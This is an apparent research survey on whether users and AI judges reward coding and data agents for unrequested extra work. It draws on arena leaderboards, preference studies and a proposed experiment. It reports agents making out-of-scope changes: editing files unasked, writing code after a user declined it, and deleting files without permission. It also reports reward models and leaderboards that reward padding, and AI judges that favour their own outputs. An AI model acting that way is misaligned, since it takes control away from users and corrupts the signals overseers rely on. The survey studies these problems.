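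Sometimes the more complete output is the one that did everything the user asked. Arena, a company that runs several public leaderboards, found that agents usually cover every part of a request with several parts, and that when they fall short, they typically leave one part incomplete. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI-made documents, slides and spreadsheets with the work of human experts. When they preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. Some of DSArena's votes for completeness could also have gone to the output that followed the instructions more fully.

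### Which features went with winning

In the raw counts, the analysis that took longer won 69.3% of the time. That could simply mean that better models take longer. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues added features of the analyses to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(odds that A wins) = d + (mA − mB) + w1z1 + … + w9z9

Here mA and mB are the baseline strengths of the two models, and d allows for any tendency to pick the analysis in position A. Each z is the gap between A and B on one feature, such as the number of figures, measured on a log scale in standard deviations, and each w is the weight of that gap. Because the baseline strengths already account for one model being better than another on average, the weights depend on the remaining variation, such as whether a model beats a given rival more often when its report has unusually many figures.

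Raising e to the power w gives an odds ratio, the factor by which an extra standard deviation of the feature multiplies the odds of winning, with the two models and the other eight features held fixed.

| Analysis with more of this feature | Share of votes won | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |
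| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) |
| Words | 68.3% | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| Pages | 50.4% | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |

An odds ratio of 1.68 turns even odds into 1.68 to 1, a 63% chance of winning (1.68/2.68). The ratios multiply, so an analysis one standard deviation ahead in each of figures, tables and running time would have odds of about 4.2 to 1, or an 81% chance.

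Word count, page count and the number of tool calls had no clear effects of their own. The wordier report won 68.3% of the time, apparently because wordier reports also tended to have more tables and come from longer runs. The intervals for word and page counts are wide, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. In the PRISM chatbot ratings, by contrast, length had the largest effect of any feature.

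The result for running time is the hardest of these to interpret. Users had to wait for both analyses, so they may have rewarded apparent effort, as the customers of Buell and Norton's travel site did. But an agent that runs longer can also try more models and fix more of its own mistakes.

### What the regression can't separate

These associations don't show that adding a figure to a report would win votes. Adjusting for the model removes differences in average strength between models, but the same model still has good and bad runs. If an agent misreads the data and gives up early, its report will probably have few figures, and the user may reject it because it is wrong. The regression has no measure of correctness, so it would attribute the other report's win to its figures.

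Whether users vote for figures and tables themselves matters less for training than for understanding users. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models on votes like these, possibly combined with automated checks of correctness. If work with figures and tables wins more often, a reward model may learn to score it higher even if users were voting for something else, and an agent could then raise its score by adding charts.

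The votes may also overrepresent patient users. Some people stopped a slow run once the other analysis was ready, and 80.6% of those stops came within ten minutes. The result for running time comes from completed comparisons, so it is weak evidence about users who wouldn't wait.

The evidence on out-of-scope additions is indirect. An open-ended question about a dataset leaves room for a lot of analysis, and a reader can skip an unwanted chart. The validation code in Output B, the larger fix to the export function, is harder to ignore because it changes what the program does. DSArena's closest measure of unrequested files is the number of files generated. Its effect is small, and the interval only just excludes 1, which is fairly weak evidence in a regression with nine features.

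Assessors don't always prefer fuller reports, either. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two research agents in TREC, a long-running programme for testing search systems. In the first batch of comparisons, assessors strongly preferred the agent that covered fewer items on a checklist of expected information. Its reports averaged 805 words and 17 references, while the other agent's averaged 951 words and 29 references. Differences in length didn't predict the assessors' preferences. In a second batch, which used other topics and a different procedure, assessors leaned toward the other agent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

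### Users and AI judges on the same pairs

Sun and colleagues also had three LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro, vote on 500 of the pairs. Each agreed with the user's vote about 67% of the time. Human raters also disagree with each other. In *GDPval*, where an average comparison took over an hour, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another 71% of the time and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. DSArena has only one human vote per pair, so nobody knows how often two of its users would have agreed.

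Users in this sample chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. They chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the judges. The judges chose analyses with more tool calls more often than users did (67.9% against 60.6%), as well as those with more generated files (71.7% against 64.9%). Both groups usually chose the slower analysis, judges slightly more often.

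The gaps for figures and pages may be specific to this sample. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the report with more pages 50.4% of the time and the one with more figures 57.2% of the time. A random sample of 500 would rarely differ from the overall rate by more than about five points, yet the rate for pages is 18.5 points higher in the sample. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference. Judges chose the report with more figures about as often as users did across all votes, and chose the one with more pages more often than users did, so users in general may not favour either more than judges do.

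The judges' preference for tool calls and files is more robust. It shrinks to about four points but remains when the judges' rates are compared with the users' rates across all the votes. An AI judge with that preference might favour Output B because of its extra test file, but these rates aren't adjusted for quality, and the analyses with more files may also have been better.

In 37 of the pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the judges chose it 67.6% to 78.4% of the time. One user preferred a survival analysis with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other report. Two of them explained that it properly handled cases whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended, and didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.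 If they described the reports accurately, the user picked the weaker analysis.

Thirty-seven pairs are too few to establish that users prefer good charts to correct results. With 15 out of 37, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 56%, so users may have no preference either way. The judges usually voted for the more correct report, which is unsurprising because they also decided which report was more correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still chose the better-looking report in 12 of the 37 pairs. If the judges were wrong about which report was more correct in some pairs, a user who noticed the mistake and voted for the other report would be counted as preferring looks to correctness.

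Other AI graders have been only moderately good at this kind of assessment. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven of them with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. The correlations between the AI graders' marks and the assistants' ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. Most of the AI graders were much harsher than the assistants, and GPT-6 Sol's totals averaged 48 points lower out of 100. A judge that is equally harsh on two reports can still pick the better one, so the modest correlations are more worrying, although mistakes by the teaching assistants may explain some of the disagreement.

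GPT-5.6 Luna had a further conflict of interest because it was both a judge and one of the 12 models being compared. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Of the three judges, Luna ranked the models least like the users did, but self-preference isn't the only possible reason.

### Votes on computer tasks

Correctness played a much larger role in a second arena, *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. A user chooses a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, opens files or websites on it, and writes a task. Two unnamed agents then attempt the task on identical machines. The user watches a step-by-step replay of both attempts, picks a winner or declares a tie, and marks each agent's work as correct, partially correct or wrong. After filtering,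 there were 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants.

Users marked the best agent's work correct 52.3% of the time and the worst agent's 8.6%, and agents that were correct more often won more votes. When both agents were correct, doing more brought no advantage. On average, the winner took about one step and two seconds less than the loser, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent preference for shorter or longer runs.

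One user wanted to encrypt a contract with a password and asked the agent to verify the encryption by reopening the file. The losing agent repeatedly typed the password into a box that wasn't active. The winning agent set the password, saved and closed the file, reopened it, and entered the password to check that it worked. This took 36 steps, many of them for the check, which was part of the job because the user had asked for it.

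How agents worked also seemed to matter. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Agents that repeated nearly identical actions lost more often. Agents won more often when their displayed reasoning contained more words such as "retry" or "mistake", which the team took as signs of self-correction. But those agents were also correct more often, so users may have been rewarding the result.

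The team examined 100 selected cases more closely and found that users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed, if it understood the task, made partial progress or tried to recover from its errors. This resembles the "good-effort bonus" that Zhou and colleagues saw in simulated users, but these users were real. Because the cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate how common this preference is.

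The importance of correctness may be somewhat exaggerated, because the same people voted and marked correctness on one form, and someone who liked an agent's work might have marked it more generously. Still, the marks weren't arbitrary. When three other people labelled 100 runs independently, their agreement on correctness was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why the two arenas differ

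Part of the difference comes from the agents. Sun and colleagues included only models that could reliably complete a data analysis, so many of their users were probably choosing between two usable reports. In Computer Agent Arena, even the best agent succeeded only about half the time. Users can choose easily when only one agent has completed the task, such as locking a PDF.

The voting rules also affect the results. About a third of the votes in Computer Agent Arena were ties, including cases where both agents did badly. DSArena recorded a winner every time, so a user still had to choose when two reports seemed equally good, and a few extra charts could decide the vote.

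But neither point explains why longer runs had no advantage when both desktop agents were correct. The likely reason is that another five minutes of data analysis can add a model or chart to the report, while ten more clicks in a desktop task still produce the same locked PDF. DSArena's results partly fit this explanation, since tool calls had no clear effect there once the regression accounted for the other features.

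Users can also tell more easily whether a PDF asks for a password than whether a regression is sound. In the armour experiment by Kruger and colleagues, people gave more weight to hours of work when a blurred picture made quality harder to judge. DSArena's users may likewise have relied on charts and on how complete the work looked because they couldn't easily check the statistics. Neither arena tested this explanation. If it is right, coding agents gain most from additions when the user can't easily check the code.

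The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. DSArena's regression has no variable for correctness, and Wang and colleagues didn't count added content. Correctness could matter just as much to DSArena's users, who cited accuracy in nearly half of the votes they gave reasons for. Neither team recorded whether an agent had done something outside the request, so users could have rewarded or punished such actions without the data showing it.

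Users also vote only once, at the end of a task, before they have had to live with the result. Arena now ranks agents by assigning models to real sessions at random and comparing signals such as approvals, complaints and whether the agent carried out a correction. According to Arena, most opening messages hand over a whole job, but after the first response users take back control far more often than they hand over more. They could be reacting to unrequested work, but ordinary mistakes would have the same effect.

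## Public leaderboards for coding and web apps

Public coding leaderboards also collect a single vote per comparison, usually between small web apps built from scratch. Arena, then called LMArena, launched WebDev Arena in December 2024. A user typed a request, such as "Build a simple chess game", and two unnamed models each wrote an app. The user tried both and picked a winner, declared a tie or marked both as bad. The leaderboard ranked the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

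According to LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, half of the requests had 11 tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer. Many users chose a sample prompt from the main screen instead of writing their own. When Arena removed repeated prompts, votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the ranking barely changed.

### What a short request leaves open

A simple chess game needs a board and pieces that move, and it probably needs to reject illegal moves. It's unclear from the request whether it should include a computer opponent. A clock, an undo button and a choice of board colours are further from the request, and the word "simple" is a reason to leave them out, though a voter might still like them.

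Vague requests are common. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gathered 369 requests from an internal copy of Arena's current coding platform at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, and classed 63.4% of them as less than fully specified. When a request is underspecified, it is often impossible to tell whether an extra feature fulfills the request thoroughly or goes beyond it.

WebDev Arena expanded the task through its own instructions to the models. It told each model that it was an expert engineer and "a great UI/UX designer", promised it a million-dollar tip, and asked for an interactive app with consistent colours and good spacing. Both models got the same instructions, so these can't explain why one app beat the other. But a model that built the plainest possible chess game would have left out part of what it was asked to do.

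In November 2025 Arena moved the leaderboard to a new platform, Code Arena, where models work as agents that create, read and edit files. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* lists functionality, usability and fidelity to the request, along with design and taste, as the criteria voters assess. Voters judging fidelity could mark down unrequested features, but a chess game with an added clock still matches a request for a chess game. By June 2026 the leaderboard had 391,241 votes on 90 models.

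None of these criteria covers code maintenance. WebDev Arena made models put everything in one file, which Arena admitted was unlike real software projects. Code Arena displays the source code and lets users reopen their sessions, so voters can inspect the code. But they don't have to fix the chess clock when it breaks or work around it when adding a feature. Patel and colleagues' agents often did worse when they had to build on another agent's code, and a vote cast after trying the app can't reflect that problem.

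A new app also has no earlier behaviour to break. An unwanted chess clock only adds clutter, but the validation in Output B, the larger fix to the export function, could stop exports that used to work. Votes on new apps are therefore weak evidence of how users would judge unrequested changes to their own code.

### Style control on the chat leaderboard

Arena's older leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, had a similar problem with long and heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group which then ran it, introduced an adjustment called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains that the method adds each answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues later used the same approach for data analyses in DSArena.

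For each feature, LMSYS measured the gap between answers A and B as a share of their total:

gap = (feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

A 20-token difference gives a length gap of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS put the gaps on a common scale, then jointly estimated a weight for each feature and the strengths of the models. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, about eight times that of lists (0.031), the next largest. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

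The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two top-ranked models kept their places. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the adjustment for formatting than from the one for length, so it may have lost more votes because of its plain presentation than because of its brevity.

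LMSYS called the analysis observational and warned that length and quality can go together. A model that writes out its reasoning may produce a longer and better answer. Style control would then take away credit the model deserved.

### No announced equivalent for apps

Headers and bold text have little to do with whether a chess game is overbuilt, so an equivalent control for apps would have to count things like buttons, screens, animations or lines of code. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which Arena says includes every change to its ranking methods since July 2025, lists no such control for Code Arena up to late October 2026. An unlisted control may exist, but Arena has announced comparable corrections for other leaderboards. In May 2026 it began correcting some votes for a bias toward the model shown on the left and for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote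 the earlier turns. It applied these corrections to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, and didn't mention code.

The chat adjustment might not work for apps. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search while it studied the difference. Apps are harder to adjust for, because a button is often part of what the user asked for. An adjustment that just counted buttons would penalize complete apps along with padded ones.

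Arena also tests whether changes to its interface shift votes, and compensates for any effect. This adjusts the ranking for changes in how the site displays apps, but not for voters' preference for apps with more in them.

### Whether the votes track quality

If votes mostly rewarded decoration, vote results should often differ from the results of careful testing. Liu and colleagues compared the two for a different reason. They had built an automated tester to save the cost of human voting and wanted to know how well its scores matched people's preferences. An AI agent clicks through each app while software records which parts of the code have run. When the agent stops reaching new code, another model suggests what to try next. AI judges then score the app's looks, its usability, and the share of the user's requirements it meets, with each counting for a third of the total.

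The tester gave the higher score to the app the human voter chose in 168 of 197 votes (85.3%) from Tencent's internal arena. Agreement rose from 48 of 65 votes when the two apps had nearly equal scores to 49 of 50 when the scores were far apart. In the one exception, the voter chose a polished Sudoku game over a plainer one, although the polished game crashed when play began and the plainer one worked.

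Six annotators had reviewed every vote and corrected the ones they considered careless, so the users' original votes may have matched the tester less often. The high agreement shows that clear differences in overall quality usually decided the vote, but it doesn't show that voters ignored looks, which make up a third of the score.

The requirements score gives no credit for extras, because its checklists cover only what the user asked for. But the models differed little on it. Their apps met about 94% of the listed requirements on average, and the best and worst models were about 10 percentage points apart or less on each type of requirement. The gap for looks was almost 27 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol came eighth of 17 models for meeting requirements, first for looks and second overall. When both apps do nearly everything the user asked for, voters have to choose on other grounds,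 which could include additional features. Liu and colleagues didn't count features, so we can't tell from their data whether extra features affected the votes.

Voters may also give too little weight to qualities they can't see. In *ArtifactsBench* (2025), another Tencent team used AI judges to score apps on ten criteria, based on screenshots and the code. Their ranking of models was 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's, compared with 69.4% for an older benchmark. But OpenAI's o3-mini ranked slightly higher with the AI judges than with voters. The team attributed this to code that was robust, fast and easy to extend, strengths that "human preference may underweight". They didn't test this explanation separately, and it concerns only one model, but it is plausible because someone who only plays the chess game can't tell how hard it would be to extend.

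The *ArtifactsBench* judges also marked down redundant code, and their ranking still closely matched the voters'. But models that scored well on visual criteria also tended to score well on code, so the two rankings could agree even if voters never considered the code. The agreement therefore doesn't show that voters dislike redundancy.

### Pressure on developers

Developers have good reason to care about arena rankings. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by Chatbot Arena scores. Both Tencent teams validated their own benchmarks against Arena's coding leaderboards, and *ArtifactsBench* calls WebDev Arena "a de facto gold standard" for human preferences in web development. Tencent also collects its own votes through an internal copy of Code Arena.

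There is also evidence that developers have adapted to the chat leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions described undisclosed private testing on Chatbot Arena that let companies publish only the scores they liked. They also found that companies with closed models got more data from the arena than open-model developers, and argued that these advantages let developers overfit their models to the arena.

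Private testing can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 15 points too high. If the versions differ in style, choosing the winner also selects for the style voters prefer.

The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before its release, they have labelled its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

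Arena's votes also serve as training data. In October 2026 Arena reported that training on 5 million votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria, had moved an image model to second place on its leaderboard. For apps, it had an AI agent use and judge each app, then trained a model on those judgments alone, without votes. The model gained 50 Arena points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would beat its earlier version about 57% of the time. This result shows that a developer can train a model to climb an app leaderboard. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also ranked models with reward models based on its users' preferences since July 2026.

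The pressure to win votes is well documented, but the claim that it makes coding agents add unrequested features is an inference. Supporting it would require evidence that apps with more features win more votes when they work equally well, and that developers then train for those features. Neither Arena's announcements about its coding leaderboards nor Tencent's tests provide that evidence. Extra features could also lose votes, because each one is another thing that can fail, and an app that won't start is unlikely to win. Voters marked both apps as bad in 18% of WebDev Arena's votes, often because the code didn't compile or relied on a library that didn't exist.

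### Agent Arena

Arena ranks agents in real sessions without using paired votes. It launched this ranking in June 2026 as Agent Arena. Arena assigns the models at random, so differences in average results can be attributed to the models rather than to the kinds of users who pick them. The ranking originally used five signals. Arena has since removed a penalty for trying to use tools that don't exist from the main ranking and redefined two other signals.

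Suppose an agent on this platform produces Output B when the user wanted only the date fixed. The four current signals would treat the validation, tests and README edit differently:

| Signal | What it measures | Effect of the unwanted additions |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion | The user's final approval or disapproval of the task | None, unless they lead the user to disapprove |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | Negative if the user complains, positive if the user is impressed |
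| Steerability | How well each turn satisfies the user, including whether it needs correcting | Negative if the user asks the agent to undo them |
| Bash Reliability | The share of the agent's command-line calls that fail through its own mistakes | None from the additions themselves |

The original version of Steerability could have rewarded Output B because it only measured what happened after a correction. An agent that added validation and removed it on request earned a success, while an agent that made the one-line fix earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena began giving agents credit for turns that need no correction. Bash Reliability measures failures per call, so an agent that successfully runs many unnecessary commands can still improve its score.

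The other three signals depend on the user noticing the additions and objecting to them. Users can easily miss additions, because agents wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session in one week that Arena examined. A user who sees the correct date in the exported file may approve the work without opening the new validation code.

The ranking also doesn't penalize an agent for the time and money that additional work takes. Arena's *Coding Index*, which applies the four signals to coding sessions, covered 69 models and more than a million sessions by 22 November 2026. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2 on its maximum setting, typically took an hour and cost $33.11 per task, compared with 26 minutes and $8.60 for the runner-up. Arena displays both figures beside the scores but doesn't include them in the index. The longer runs might reflect careful checking, unneeded work or a slower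 model.

Since August 2026, users have also been able to connect their own code projects. The agent proposes changes, which the user can review line by line before accepting. Unlike people voting on a chess game, these users may have to maintain whatever they accept. But the four signals don't include whether they accept the changes.

Arena measures unrequested actions more directly in its Alignment Index, a ranking introduced in October 2026 with 27 models and 90,000 sessions. One of its three measures is "Unauthorized Action", which Arena defines as acting beyond the user's request or permissions. Taken literally, this definition covers both Output B's validation and the more serious cases that Arena highlights, such as deleting files without permission. An agent's result on this measure does not affect its place in the Coding Index.

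## Controlled comparisons of proactive and minimal responses

Experiments can isolate the effect of initiative better than leaderboard votes can, by having one model respond to the same situation with and without it. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) did this for conversational advice in *ProactBench*, and people clearly preferred the replies with unrequested advice. It is much less clear that they would prefer unrequested changes to their code.

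### ProactBench's preference study

ProactBench uses 198 conversations with simulated users to test whether a model notices needs that the user has implied but not stated. The preference study used only moments when the user signals that the task is finished. In one conversation, a user who has been preparing an event installation says the paperwork is final and loading the car comes next. One reply wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing in reverse order of installation, so the projector stand comes out first. Only the second counts as proactive, because it turns a detail the user mentioned into useful advice. Stock offers of further help don't count as proactive either.

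Harfi and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 191 such moments twice. For the plain reply, they gave the model only the conversation. For the proactive reply, they added the scoring criteria for that moment, which described what a proactive answer had to do. They then showed 80 of these pairs to eight online workers with experience of AI annotation, who saw the two replies side by side in random order and didn't know which was which.

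Workers made 146 judgments, two of them ties. They preferred the proactive reply in 80% of the other 144 (95% interval 74% to 86%). On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a gap of about 1.4, more than three times the gap for a 60% preference. An AI judge had already graded the plain replies for proactivity. Workers preferred the proactive reply in 82.5% of comparisons where the plain reply had failed, 85.2% where it had partly passed, and 70.3% where it had passed. The last figure comes from only 37 comparisons (interval 56% to 83%).

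The answer options are a serious problem. Workers could choose "Response 1 is more helpful and proactive", the same statement about Response 2, or "About the same". Workers who found one response more proactive and the other more helpful had no suitable option. The wording also suggested that proactivity was good, and nobody knows how much this affected the votes.

The 144 votes also cover only 45 of the 80 pairs. The reported p-value, below one in a trillion, is calculated as if the votes were independent, although only eight people cast them. Six of the eight chose the proactive reply at least 80% of the time, and a seventh rated six pairs and split evenly. The eighth worked fast, at a median of 20 seconds per comparison, and chose the proactive reply in only 4 of 20. Excluding this worker under the team's attentiveness rule raises the proactive reply's overall share of votes to 89.5%.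 However, random clicking would rarely produce so lopsided a result, and people who skim may prefer plainer replies.

Harfi and colleagues don't mention matching the replies for length and give no word counts, so length bias could account for part of the preference. But proactive replies don't have to be longer. In one published example from two other models, a useful packing checklist and a paragraph of empty good wishes are each a little over 50 words.

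A bigger difficulty in applying these results to coding agents is that most workers were comparing useful advice with almost nothing. Of Gemini's plain replies that failed, 61% were generic farewells, 25% repeated finished work and 13% were curt acknowledgements. Output A, the one-line fix to the export function, by contrast, does the job the user asked for. The plain replies that passed already contained some unrequested advice, so those comparisons were between two proactive replies.

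All the additions were also advice, and a user can ignore a packing tip in a second or two. For the export function, the closest equivalent is a sentence mentioning that the function accepts malformed dates. ProactBench gives fairly good evidence that people like that kind of sentence, but almost none about whether they'd like the agent to write the validation code unasked.

Harfi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model at one kind of moment, and that the criteria may have improved replies partly by telling the model that someone would grade it. They still suggest generating training pairs this way, with the preferred reply "known by construction". They say they want models to learn when initiative is welcome, and they recommend adding data from real users. Without that data, the proactive reply would be preferred in every pair, and a reward model would be trained on no cases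 where the user wanted less.

### Assistants that step in unasked

Unrequested help from a programming assistant can interrupt users or change their code. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three assistants that volunteered suggestions. The basic version offered three suggestions at a time when the student paused, with at least 20 seconds between rounds. A second version could also preview a code change for the student to accept or reject. A third offered five suggestions at a time and waited only 5 seconds between rounds.

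All three versions raised the share of tests passed compared with the chatbot, by 18% for the basic version, 12.1% for the one with previews and 11.6% for the one with frequent suggestions. 90% of students preferred the basic version to the chatbot and 80% preferred the one with previews, but only 47% preferred the frequent version. Students called it distracting and annoying, although it improved their test results about as much as the version with previews.

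The comparison with the chatbot is flawed because only the other assistants could see the student's code. One student called the chatbot "pretty useless" for that reason. Access to the code must explain some of the gain and some of the preference.

Most of the popular suggestions also fell within the assigned work. Some tasks required students to think of a new feature, look for bugs and write tests. Suggestions about new functionality or hidden bugs made up 36 of the 69 that students formally accepted. Five of the six they rejected were about efficiency or code structure, which weren't rewarded in the tasks. The students liked help with their assigned work, but this is weak evidence that they would welcome help beyond it.

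An assistant that edits code without waiting for approval is closer to an overeager agent. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of a coding assistant built on GPT-4 with 18 computer science students. One acted only on request, while another sent messages and edited code unprompted. The third did the same as the second but also showed its own cursor and attached discussions to the relevant lines.

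| Average | On request | Unprompted | Unprompted, with cursor and local discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to interpret a response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions, from 1 to 7 | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Students needed less time to make sense of unprompted help, but they didn't finish their tasks significantly faster. They used 53% of the 398 unprompted interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and dismissed or reversed 12% as disruptive. Six students worried about relying too much on the assistant and losing control. One described "fighting against the AI" over the plan for the code. Another told the assistant they would write an import statement themselves, but it wrote the statement anyway. Unrequested changes can irritate professionals too. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025)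 describes a developer who remarked, "well, that's not nice", after his agent, without instructions, changed a file he was editing.

Timing matters even when the assistant only makes suggestions. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as an assistant suggested code improvements unprompted. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after a commit, when they had saved a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, for example after they had turned down an AI edit. The assistant never made these changes unasked, so the study can't show whether developers would have minded that more.

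None of these experiments collected preference judgments on finished work. A rater who compares finished patches doesn't experience the interruptions that bothered the students in Pu and colleagues' study, and so might approve of an assistant that would be very frustrating to work with.

### Asking first or acting first

The best comparison of suggestion with execution concerns calendars and emails rather than code. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, had 30 students and professionals read scenarios and choose between two agents. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to book short language-review sessions but insists on confirming each one first. Both agents pick the same free slot, but one asks for approval while the other books the session and then reports it. In other scenarios, the user has told the agent to go ahead without asking. When the content was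 equal, participants chose the agent that respected the user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons.

Oh and colleagues then made the obedient agent's work slightly worse, for instance by leaving out one translation. When the user had required approval, participants still chose the obedient agent, which asked first, 68.3% of the time over one that did complete work without permission. When the user had waived approval, participants chose the obedient agent only 15% of the time, and otherwise chose one that asked needlessly but did complete work. They apparently thought overstepping was worse than unnecessary caution, but good work could outweigh either.

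Mistakes of this kind also had a lasting effect on trust. In week-long scenarios where the agent's work was always correct, ignoring the user's wishes about approval lowered trust by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and returning to the desired behaviour restored only 1.27 points. A preference judgment made after a single task would not capture that later loss.

The results apply only partly to the export function. The users in these scenarios had stated a rule, and participants mostly applied it whether or not they shared the preference behind it, but the user with the wrong date has said nothing about validation. Deleting a calendar entry is also much easier than finding and removing code that several other functions now depend on.

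AI judges may give less weight to permission than these participants did. Oh and colleagues had two language models rate how much users would likely trust agents carrying out tasks, and the ratings correlated more strongly with task performance (0.70) than with respect for the user's wishes about approval. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.72 out of 5 for understandability, although it matched those wishes only 52.4% of the time. The judges and the participants rated different material, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

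### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between two results that differ only in that one includes an out-of-scope change. Several recent papers vary how far agents go beyond a request, but they measure the agents' behavior, not anyone's preferences. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks each. The agents made out-of-scope changes in 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks. Adding a statement of what each request authorized reduced the number to zero for all three.

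Showing raters those before-and-after results would not isolate the effect of out-of-scope actions, because other things changed as well. Claude Code's final results matched the reference answers 25% of the time before the statement and 94% after it, a much larger change than out-of-scope actions could explain. A 40-task pilot, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), has the same problem. Telling agents which files and other materials mattered cut their extra edits from 56 to 22, but it also cut the necessary edits they missed from 62 to 34.

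Additions can break the requested work. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an agent that solved a task with a 24-line patch. When two AI reviewers advised it, the agent wrote 32 lines, including a new method it added because one reviewer asked about a hypothetical use. The longer patch failed the hidden tests. A rater who rejected this patch might be objecting to the addition or to the broken code.

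A proper test would therefore build the outputs by hand. For the export function, it needs six:

| Core fix | No addition | Addition offered | Addition carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Date fixed | Same fix, with an offer to reject malformed dates | Same fix, with that validation added |
| Faulty | Date fixed for the reported user but wrong in another time zone | Same faulty fix and the offer | Same faulty fix and the validation |

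The lines that repair the date would be identical across each row. The researchers would have to remove Output B's tests and README edit, leaving the validation as the only addition. They could confirm that the validation is unnecessary by undoing it and rerunning the tests, as Goel and colleagues did. They would also need to check that the project's rules don't require it. The validation should work, at least in the main experiment, or raters might mark it down for bugs.

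The agent's closing message needs as much care as the code. All the messages should be about the same length, and in the version where the agent does the extra work, the message should disclose the validation. Lim and Neo distinguish asking first, disclosing a change with a way to undo it, disclosing it afterwards and staying silent. The last of these would be worth testing separately. In the version where the agent only offers to do the work, the offer should be specific, because vague offers are easy to ignore. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), many of the agent's follow-up suggestions were non-specific, and developers replied to only 7% of all its suggestions.

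Half the raters would do a light review, with two minutes to read the message and look at an exported file in which the reported date is correct. The other half would do a full review, reading every changed line and running the function on dates from several time zones. Light review is realistic, since *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that, among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, 52% became more likely to approve it over time and 28% became less likely.

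Raters would then answer a neutral question, such as which result they would rather receive, with ties allowed. Each output's score could take the form

score = cC + oO + xX

where C is 1 if the core fix is correct, O is 1 if the agent offers the validation and X is 1 if it carries it out. A Bradley–Terry fit would estimate the weights c, o and x separately for light and full review. A further term could test whether additions matter more when the core fix is faulty.

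As an invented example, suppose full review gives c = 1.5 and x = 0.4. A correct plain fix would lead a faulty fix with validation by 1.1 and win 75% of the time. If raters under light review mostly missed the fault, c might drop to 0.3, and the faulty fix would win about 52% of the time. An experiment that used only correct fixes couldn't detect this change.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
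| The carried-out addition beats both alternatives, even under full review | Raters want the extra work and don't mind that the agent didn't ask. Their judgments would directly reward out-of-scope additions. |
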